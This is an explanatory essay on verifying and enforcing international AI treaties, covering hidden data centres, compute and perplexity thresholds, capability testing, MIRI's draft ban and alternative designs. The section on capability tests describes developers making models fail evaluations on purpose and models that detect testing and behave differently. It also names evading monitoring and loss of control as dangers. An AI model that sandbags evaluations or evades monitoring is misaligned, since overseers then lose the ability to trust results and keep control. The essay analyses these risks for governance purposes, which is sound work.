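Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, owners would have to switch off chips when inspectors cannot be confident about what they are doing, and inspectors would check that the chips stay off. Confirming that a building is drawing no power is far easier than working out what 100,000 chips are calculating. A complete halt would therefore be easier to verify than a rule that allowed some training and banned the rest, but it would cost the owner much more.

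### Finding hidden data centres

Random checks of a list of chips cannot reveal a chip that was never on it, just as accounts of nuclear material could not reveal Iraq's secret plants. Unlike nuclear work, training a model leaves no particles for inspectors to detect, so they would have to find the chips, the building or somebody who knew about them.

Large data centres are the easiest to detect. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment to match. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the building might cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers on such a small site would stand out. One satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

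The owner of 1,000 chips can cool them with air-cooled units like those on supermarkets and offices. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures still show only the outside, and a government can refuse to let drones fly over.

Electricity records have similar limits. Steady power use day and night distinguishes data centres from most offices, but not from aluminium smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines, and a power company's records do not show what the electricity is for. Researchers estimated that in 2023 the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough that inspectors could conceivably visit them, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for 100 H100s.

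These limits assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government trying to hide its chips could perhaps conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. They caution that their 10,000-chip threshold for satellites rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Inspectors could also start with sales records. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them but had located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million with no known owner. That would be enough for 50 clusters as large as the one in the earlier training example.

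Tracking each new chip from the factory to its rack would stop this hidden stock from growing, and the concentrated supply chain makes that feasible. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking to searching for secret buildings. It would still miss the chips that companies sold before the agreement began. Those will wear out and fall behind newer models, but some may be useful for years.

The remaining source of evidence is the many people who work on a large AI model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, without counting many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and his co-authors suggest that such staff meet inspectors regularly and have anonymous ways to report violations, perhaps with rewards. This would be cheap and has precedents. However, a government could pick a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and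 that team could be smaller still if AI did more of the research.

A tip or a suspicious photograph would only identify a building. Inspectors would then need the right to enter it at short notice, as in a challenge inspection under the CWC, and a government would have to be willing to request the inspection.

### Small and scattered training runs

Most published verification methods are for training runs that use thousands of chips for months. Developers evading an agreement would have good reason to work differently. Scher and Thiergart expect them to spread a prohibited run across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, which are too small for satellites to detect reliably.

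At the speed assumed earlier, a site with 5,000 H100s would need 347 days for a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Four such sites working together would need 87 days, plus some delay from the connections between them, though researchers are getting better at training over slow links. If the compute needed for the same result keeps falling about threefold a year, one site could achieve it in under four months by the following year.

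Chip tracking copes better than satellites do when a violator spreads chips across many sites. A violation that takes 20,000 chips leaves the same gap in the records whether the chips are in one building or forty. Baker and colleagues make this point about both tracking and whistleblowers, since scattered sites still need chips and staff. But the gap becomes harder to find as the number of chips needed shrinks, and tracking does not cover the graphics cards in gaming computers. Shavit deliberately leaves those out because monitoring them would mean policing what people do on their own machines. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes much closer to doing that, since it would monitor clusters with as few as 16 H100s. Inspectors could check such a cluster if its owner declared it, but they would have almost no chance of finding a hidden one.

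Modifying an existing model usually takes much less compute than training a new one, so a developer who starts from published weights may never come near a limit on large runs. Shavit's 232 inspectors might also catch a violation as late as 30 days after the run had ended, when the developer could already have copied the finished model to hardware that none of these methods would find. He notes that the agency could catch violations earlier by looking for runs a fraction of the size, which would take proportionally more checks.

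## Could a treaty define a dangerous AI capability?

A treaty could define dangerous AI well enough to decide which systems inspectors should examine, but probably not with a single number or test. Regulators can estimate training compute before a model exists, but developers need less of it every year for the same result. Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, but developers can game them. A rule about purpose, like the CWC's general purpose criterion, covers people who misuse a model but not a well-meaning developer who loses control of one. The CWC combines its broad rule with a list that members can update. An AI agreement could do the same, though members would have to update the list much faster.

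| Line drawn by | Existing rule | A case it misses | A case it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | EU AI Act: more than 10²⁵ FLOP | A small model that designs poisons | An old model that much cheaper ones now outperform |
| Capability | Developers' own thresholds, such as helping novices make weapons | A dangerous model whose developer tested it badly | A capable model that only vetted defence laboratories can use |
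| Purpose | Budapest Convention: programs made mainly for hacking | A peaceful developer who loses control | A researcher who probes a system without permission in order to warn its owner |

### Training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Developers may legally exceed this threshold, so it works like the CWC's Schedules, which determine what companies must declare. The Act uses compute as a proxy for capability, since it is aimed at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

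These exceptions are needed because compute is a rough guide to danger. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, which puts it above the EU's limit. At the threefold yearly improvement described earlier, a developer could match GPT-4 three years later with less than a tenth of that limit. The new model would then not count as a systemic risk, even though GPT-4 still would and is no more capable.

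Specialised models can be dangerous at a tiny fraction of this size. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an experiment with a model they normally used to find drugs. They changed the model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours on the company's own server, it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them. Any limit on training compute low enough to cover this model would also have restricted ordinary research.

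A compute rule can also miss changes to an existing model. Under European Commission guidance from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and someone could remove the model's safeguards with far less.

California set its threshold ten times higher than the EU's. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws too. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's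 Loss Curve*, 2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Little more than a year after the law passed, California's definition therefore leaves out most of Anthropic's new models, although the company still has duties under the law if any of its models exceeded the threshold.

The disclosure set off an argument on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to monitor might already be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's figure covered "most" of its models, and he guessed that its strongest had used more. Nesov is right that the figure does not show where the danger begins, but it suggests a problem for a treaty's drafters,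 who would probably have relied on outsiders' estimates of how much compute a leading model takes, and those estimates were too high.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different yardstick on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The usual form is its logarithm, also called the loss:

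log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here *n* is the number of tokens in a test passage, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower score. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is normal, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to more than 45%. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured these scores on computer code it had kept out of the training data.

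Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when scores reach about 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%. He does not know what those capabilities will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He wants companies to agree on a limit and stay within it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading the reasoning it writes.

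Perplexity has two advantages over the other yardsticks. A more efficient training method lowers a model's perplexity even without extra compute, so a perplexity limit would not go out of date the way a FLOP limit does. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred perplexity to compute for this reason. A perplexity limit also does not require anyone to guess which skill will turn out to be dangerous.

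Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea on 30 November. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would change over time. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

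Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss.

The first is that loss measures only pretraining (the text-prediction stage), not reinforcement learning (the later stage, based on rewards). Kaplan used OpenAI's loss figures to show the effect. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

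| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, whereas a safety limit needs an upper bound.

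His second objection is that companies could cheat. At almost no cost, a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply. His third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

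Companies would also have to agree on a common unit. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,200 on the same passage. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, and only the second company appears close to Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens would fix this if both companies used the same test passage.

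Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but OpenAI's own data support his first objection, which is serious enough to rule out using loss as the only limit. Besides loss, he would track how capable a model is once all its training is finished, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Auditors stationed inside the companies would check the figures.

### Tests of what a model can do

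A limit on capability would address the danger directly. Some AI companies already set such limits in voluntary safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers use these frameworks to name in advance the abilities that would create an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

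To find out whether a model has this ability, evaluators can ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of some of the key steps, half of them with the model and half without. The difference between the two success rates is the model's "uplift". Suppose that each group has 30 people, and that 3 succeed without the model and 9 with it. The uplift is 20 percentage points, and its standard error is:

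√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 30 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 30) = 0.10, or 10 points

The true uplift could therefore lie anywhere between about zero and 40 points, at 95% confidence. To reduce the margin of error to 5 points either way, evaluators would need 16 times as many people, or 480 in each group. If a treaty banned models with an uplift above 20 points, a government could dispute almost any result from a trial of a practical size. Measurement error at a plutonium plant creates a similar problem, except that each AI trial would test one model for one danger.

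Automated tests are cheaper, but they become less useful as models improve. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a broad exam for AI models, in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their results. If a treaty had relied on this exam, the scores would soon have stopped distinguishing exceptional models from ordinary ones. The latest tests may not stay useful for much longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that abilities useful for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

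A treaty would also change what companies want from a test. Today a high score is good advertising. Under a limit on capability, a company would want a low one, and it could get one in several ways:

- It could give the model too little time, or withhold the software tools that a real attacker would use.
- It could train the model to fail on the subjects being tested, and undo this afterwards.
- It could submit an early version and continue the training later.

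A model may make test results less reliable even if its developer doesn't interfere. Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and Pachocki expects this ability to increase.

Inspectors could counter some of this by keeping the questions secret and by training the model themselves to bring out its full ability. But they would need the weights, or something close to them, and a company has good commercial reasons to refuse. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that even a cooperative company may withhold important evidence from readers. Anthropic gave the evaluators unusually deep access and let them publish their main conclusions about risk, but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could say that there were redactions, but readers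 could not check its reasoning. A government reading such a report about a rival's company would have to take much of it on trust.

### One model, two purposes

The CWC avoids most of these measurements by defining chemical weapons by their intended purpose. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime does something similar for software. It requires its members to outlaw making or selling programs "designed or adapted primarily" for crimes such as breaking into computers, when the maker or seller intends them for that use. It exempts authorised testing. More than 70 countries have joined, though Russia and China have not.

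The Convention would cover a model that a criminal gang trained to write ransomware, but not a general model that is very good at finding software flaws, because nobody designed that model primarily for crime. Such models exist. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that AI models have found and exploited previously unknown flaws and have accessed databases without authorisation.

A hospital's security team could ask one of these models to look for weaknesses in its network, and a gang could ask the same model to do the same thing. Under the CWC's test, the model would be a weapon unless its type, quantity and purpose all fit a legitimate use.

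**Purpose** separates the two cases well, because the hospital has the right to test its own network and the gang has no right to test it. A company that runs the model on its own servers could ask customers to prove that they control a network before the model attacks it, much as a chemical manufacturer asks what a buyer wants the chemical for. Once a developer has published the weights, people can run the model on their own computers without anyone asking for that proof.

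**Type** is less helpful. A rule that allowed models to point out flaws but forbade them to write code that exploits those flaws would also restrict defenders, who often need working code to prove that a flaw is real and to check that a repair has worked. A model that carries out an entire break-in without human help looks more like a weapon, although companies also pay people to stage such break-ins as tests.

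**Quantity** could mean the number of copies running or the number of networks they target. A bank might run a thousand copies against its own systems, but a two-person consultancy running that many against strangers' systems would look suspicious. The quantity of a chemical indicates its purpose because a laboratory cannot turn five grams of nerve agent into five tonnes overnight. But someone with enough rented chips can turn five copies of a model into thousands within minutes. A single copy may also be enough to cause widespread harm, because one flaw in a widely used program can expose millions of computers.

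A company that monitors its users can apply the criterion to them fairly well, but the criterion is harder to apply to the model itself. Chlorine in a waterworks has one owner and one use, whereas an AI company serves millions of customers from the same weights, and almost all of them have lawful purposes but a few do not. If a treaty classed the model as a weapon because of those few, no company could offer a capable model. If it classed the model as legitimate because of the rest, a developer could build anything that had enough honest customers.

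Loss of control is a bigger problem for the criterion because it can happen without anyone having a bad purpose. In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Even if the CWC had existed then, it would not have applied, because the company kept the chemical to make pesticide. Governments deal with that kind of danger through safety law. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders describing a similar danger, that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A developer of such a system could truthfully declare that it was for curing disease.

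### Chemical weapons designed with AI

The CWC doesn't mention AI, but its ban on chemical weapons applies whether a person or an AI model designed them. Its ban on helping others make chemical weapons would also cover lending them a model for that purpose. But the treaty does not restrict owning a model that can design nerve agents, because a model is not a chemical or a munition. Whether a company breaks the law when a customer misuses its model depends on each country's legislation and probably on what the company knew.

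The OPCW's temporary working group on AI, with 15 members from 14 countries, met during 2025. In its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the group found that AI is already changing chemistry in ways that matter to the treaty. Software can plan how to make a molecule and predict how toxic it will be, which could reduce the time and expertise needed to develop a weapon. The software could also suggest chemicals, or ways of making them, that avoid everything on the Schedules.

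The group also worried about automated laboratories. Some take orders over the internet and need few skilled staff, which could change the traditional warning signs of a weapons programme. The group proposed new signs for governments to watch for, including odd patterns of questions to chemistry software, anonymous access for sensitive queries, and rapid work on new precursors without an obvious reason. It also wanted the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell such software and to warn them about misuse.

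Eight of the 16 recommendations concern how the OPCW could use AI, for example to process declarations and train inspectors. One is to use AI to search for new ways to make known nerve agents, particularly from unlisted chemicals. The results could help members decide what to add to the Schedules, but would be dangerous if they leaked.

The group did not recommend that members change the treaty, but that doesn't settle whether the general purpose criterion is coping. Hotchkiss and the group's vice-chair, Mousannif, explain in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* that the group looked only at the science and left political questions to the Director-General and the members. The criterion does cope with the legal question of whether an AI-designed poison is banned, but finding the poison is harder because inspectors mostly check for listed chemicals.

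### A list that members can update

The CWC's combination of a broad ban and a narrower list might suit AI better than either would alone. The broad rule could forbid governments and companies from using AI for mass harm or operating a system they cannot reliably control. A list of capabilities would determine which models developers must declare and open to inspection. The list might include breaking into a well-defended network without human help, or evading the developer's monitoring. A model's training compute or loss could determine whether it must be tested for these capabilities.

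The list could also partly address the risk from systems built with good intentions. A CWC member may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, even for permitted purposes. An AI treaty could similarly confine the most dangerous systems to a few supervised sites, whatever their developers wanted them for.

But a capability is harder to list than a chemical. A laboratory can compare a sample with a structural formula, and two laboratories should get the same answer. A capability has no formula, so the treaty would need a test for each one listed, and those tests would face the problems of uplift trials and deliberate failure.

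The other difficulty is how slowly a treaty's definitions can be updated. Under the CWC, the Executive Council has up to 90 days to consider a change to the Schedules, members then have 90 days to object, and an approved change normally takes effect 180 days after that. Even without a dispute, this can take about a year. The new entries for Novichok agents took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack. If the compute needed for a given AI capability fell threefold each year, it would fall about twelvefold in that time.

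An AI treaty could let a technical panel add entries that take effect at once and stay unless a majority of members vote to remove them. The EU's AI Act goes partway towards this, letting the European Commission change the Act's compute threshold if neither the European Parliament nor the member governments object within three months. Governments that are wary of each other may not want to give an international panel so much power. A faster procedure also would not remove a dilemma that GovAI describes. Rules made too early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting for evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The CWC's members waited for evidence, and added Novichok agents only after one had killed somebody.

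### Nuclear lines were negotiated too

Elisabeth Röhrlich, a University of Vienna historian who has written a history of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses was. Governments and experts worked out the thresholds through political, legal and technical bargaining, and adopted the rules that states would accept, which were not always the most reliable ones. Critics of the nuclear comparison often say that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI has none, which Röhrlich thinks misreads the past.

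The enrichment levels in earlier sections are examples of this. Nothing in physics changes abruptly when uranium reaches 20% enrichment, and Iran's limit of 3.67% was negotiated. Nuclear explosives are an even better example. In the 1960s some governments wanted them for peaceful work such as digging canals, so the NPT's drafters had to decide whether a peaceful explosive was a weapon. They chose to ban non-nuclear states from having any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose, because a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city.

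An AI treaty could therefore set a somewhat arbitrary threshold for when a model counts as dangerous, as long as the main powers accept it and inspectors can check whether a model crosses it. But negotiators would have to revise the threshold far more often than nuclear negotiators did. The 20% threshold for highly enriched uranium has lasted for decades, while California's definition of a frontier model was missing important new models within about a year.

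## What do current AI treaty proposals borrow, and what do their critics prefer?

The most complete draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban superintelligence for every member, as the CWC bans chemical weapons, but put the United States and China in charge. Other proposals borrow less. Some would withhold chips from countries that regulate AI badly, and one would inspect only national regulators. Critics of the nuclear and chemical comparisons mostly prefer technical standards, national laws or scientific panels. Governments could adopt these measures sooner, but the measures would not stop a state determined to build a dangerous system. The international initiatives of late 2026 are closer to what the critics want, since none has yet set a limit that inspectors could check.

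### MIRI's ban on superintelligence

The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids members to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a model against that definition, the draft also forbids work that brings superintelligence materially closer, and it treats any unauthorised project that exceeds its numerical limits as an attempt to build it. Unlike the CWC's general purpose criterion, the draft does not exempt unauthorised work that has a good purpose, so the ban also covers well-meaning developers who might lose control of a system.

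| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and planned compute beforehand, uses only methods on an approved list, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
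| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site, within 120 days of the treaty taking effect |

A central technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Otherwise the limits are severe. The example model from earlier sections, at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is 60 times the ceiling, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but not train successors on the same scale. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels. It required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

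The chip limit supports the training limit. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 doing low-precision arithmetic manages about 10¹⁵ operations a second, more than twice the rate used in earlier sections. The largest cluster that could legally escape monitoring would then need this long to reach the ceiling:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

An owner could therefore break the training limit with unmonitored chips, but only very slowly.

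### The ban on research

That protection would weaken if training methods kept improving. If training efficiency tripled each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take a hundredth as much after about 4.2 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3), and 16 hidden chips could then train it. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

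Scher and colleagues conclude that a treaty has to restrict research as well as chips. Their draft covers research on better ways of training general-purpose models, methods of spreading a training run across separate sites, and the design and manufacture of faster AI chips. Officials would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments must monitor, and "banned" work, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

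Neither the NPT nor the CWC goes nearly this far. The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and then dropped the case.

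To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and they cite a common belief that only hundreds are critical. Governments could also pay people to stay out of the field. A centre founded in 1994 similarly gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

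The draft's restrictions on research are probably the hardest part to verify. Millions of people know the basics of AI, and Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of them could develop a different approach on ordinary computers. Inspectors can count chips, but when they interview a researcher, they have to judge whether the answers are true.

### Who would inspect and enforce it

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would create a conference of all members, an executive council and a technical secretariat, the same three organs as the OPCW. The council would have 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide most matters by majority vote, with no vetoes.

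The fuller version by Scher and colleagues gives the council two initial members, the United States and China, who could admit others and can each veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that this membership reflects who leads in AI, and that an agreement with fewer decision-makers can adapt faster. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a compute limit immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change, whereas additions to the CWC's Schedules take about a year.

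But the two-member council weakens challenge inspections. The CWC's council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote, but the MIRI draft requires consensus to start one, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. If both agreed, inspectors would get in within 24 hours, compared with up to 108 hours under the CWC.

The two governments would therefore rely heavily on watching each other. Each would have inspectors at the other's declared sites, receive all of the technical body's information, and keep using its own satellites and spies. American and Soviet inspectors did similar work under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. As AMC Insights (2026) recounts, Americans checked every truck leaving a Soviet missile plant, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They did not need to go inside the plants because they were looking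 for large missiles. Data centre inspectors would have to enter the building, since checking the trucks that leave it would not show what the chips are computing.

The draft takes its incentives from the NPT. Only members could own large clusters of AI chips, and they would normally refuse to sell the chips to non-members. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but few governments recognise it. It could take part as it does in nuclear safeguards, where it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

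Members would first respond to a violator with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then physically disrupt its project. That might work against a small country that the United States and China both opposed. If either of them cheated, the other would face the same risk of escalation as in deterrence by sabotage, although it would probably know more about where the chips were.

### The weaknesses its authors admit

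Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues think the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as guesses, and the limits are already becoming less restrictive. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a training run at the 10²⁴ ceiling in December 2026 could match one that used nearly five times as much compute in mid-2025. The resulting model could be roughly as capable as DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025. Scher and colleagues expected some of this and set the ceiling low to allow for it.

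A more serious problem is that the draft mainly restricts training. Its authors judged in August 2025 that existing models could not do enough AI research by themselves to bring superintelligence much closer. METR has since found that these abilities are improving rapidly. Once models can do this research, inspectors have to monitor what permitted models are working on, which is much harder than detecting a training run. Scher and colleagues warned that each delay would make verification harder, and possibly impossible.

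The draft also doesn't require countries to destroy their AI chips, so a country that abandoned the agreement could act quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but everyone would lose the services that run on the chips. Scher and colleagues chose inspection instead, and say they are optimistic that it would be enough if governments were willing to enforce the rules.

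In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher accepts that AI is a much larger industry than those that earlier treaties restricted. But he argues that while a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions) would kill its owner too. If leaders believed this, they would see little to lose in a ban. Many do not, and a leader who expects to be able to control the system sees the same ban as a huge sacrifice.

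### Designs that stop short of a ban

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with national rules based on compute, such as risk assessments and approval before training. An international agency would monitor how countries applied them. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would serve as the equivalent of the NPT, denying advanced chips to states without a certified system of regulation. This resembles the nuclear exporters' rule that a buyer must accept safeguards, and it would probably work on most countries as long as they needed foreign chips. But Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI in a joint partnership, and China would have little reason to accept a lower status than the partnership's members.

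Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) use the name "NPT+" for a regime that combines non-proliferation with norms of use. The leading states would keep a dangerous technology from spreading and limit their own use of it, much as nuclear powers have avoided using their weapons since 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider NPT+ the only multilateral approach to powerful military technologies with a strong historical precedent. It is well suited to preventing terrorists or reckless governments from acquiring a harmful model. It does much less about accidents in the leading states, because a norm against misuse does not help when a system escapes its developer's control.

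For that reason, Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider an inspection regime that would bind the leaders, and an international monopoly like the one the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed in 1946. They conclude that it is too soon to tell which of the three is most feasible.

Trager and others have also proposed an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies, by checking whether each government's regulation of civilian AI met common standards. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. The model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets safety standards and audits how well governments enforce them. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other governments can impose penalties. In May 2021 the American regulator ruled that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet ICAO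 standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023.

Certification would discourage companies from moving to the country with the weakest rules. It would also keep foreign inspectors away from company secrets, since each country would inspect its own developers. But it leaves out military AI, and a government could regulate civilian AI well while running a secret project. The trade penalty would be hard to use against the United States, whose AI goes into products almost everywhere.

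*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would place a stronger check on developers. Any developer above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of its models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. These institutes already exist, which would save time, but they would need new powers. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

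Martin and Kelly, who argue that mutual restraint is rational for Washington and Beijing, proposed their own model in November 2026. It covers both the development and deployment of frontier AI, and depends on verification, reporting and independent audits. In that respect it resembles IAEA safeguards more than a ban.

| Design | Main precedent | What it forbids | Who inspects | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
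| MIRI draft | CWC duties, NPT incentives, US-Soviet inspection | Superintelligence, large training runs and some research | American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | Members, led by the United States and China |
| Secure Chips Agreement | NPT and export controls | Chip sales to uncertified states | An international AI agency | Chip-exporting states |
| NPT+ | NPT and norms against nuclear use | The spread of dangerous AI, and some uses of it | Depends on the agreement | Mainly the leading states |
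| Certification of regulators | ICAO | Trade with uncertified states | National regulators, which an international body audits | Importing and exporting states |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Safety audits | Development that auditors judge too risky | A network of safety institutes | The same institutes |

### What the critics would do instead

Many critics want governments to start with narrower tasks. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* warns against creating a broad global AI agency without a specific mandate, and suggests that the UN would achieve more by working on technical standards and AI ethics. Horowitz and Kahn, who reject the nuclear comparison, favour practical rules for each sector.

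Common standards could help with many ordinary dangers. If regulators agreed on how to test a medical model or report a security failure, companies would not have to satisfy dozens of systems, and rival governments could cooperate without much trust. Aviation is an encouraging precedent because airlines and governments learned from each crash and changed the rules. Learning from accidents would fail if nobody could recover from the accident, and a standard does not stop a government that sees an advantage in ignoring it.

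National regulation is easier to enforce. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, reports that in June 2026 the US government effectively limited how Anthropic could release its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. No treaty body could have acted that fast. But the restrictions applied only to American companies, and a later administration could drop them.

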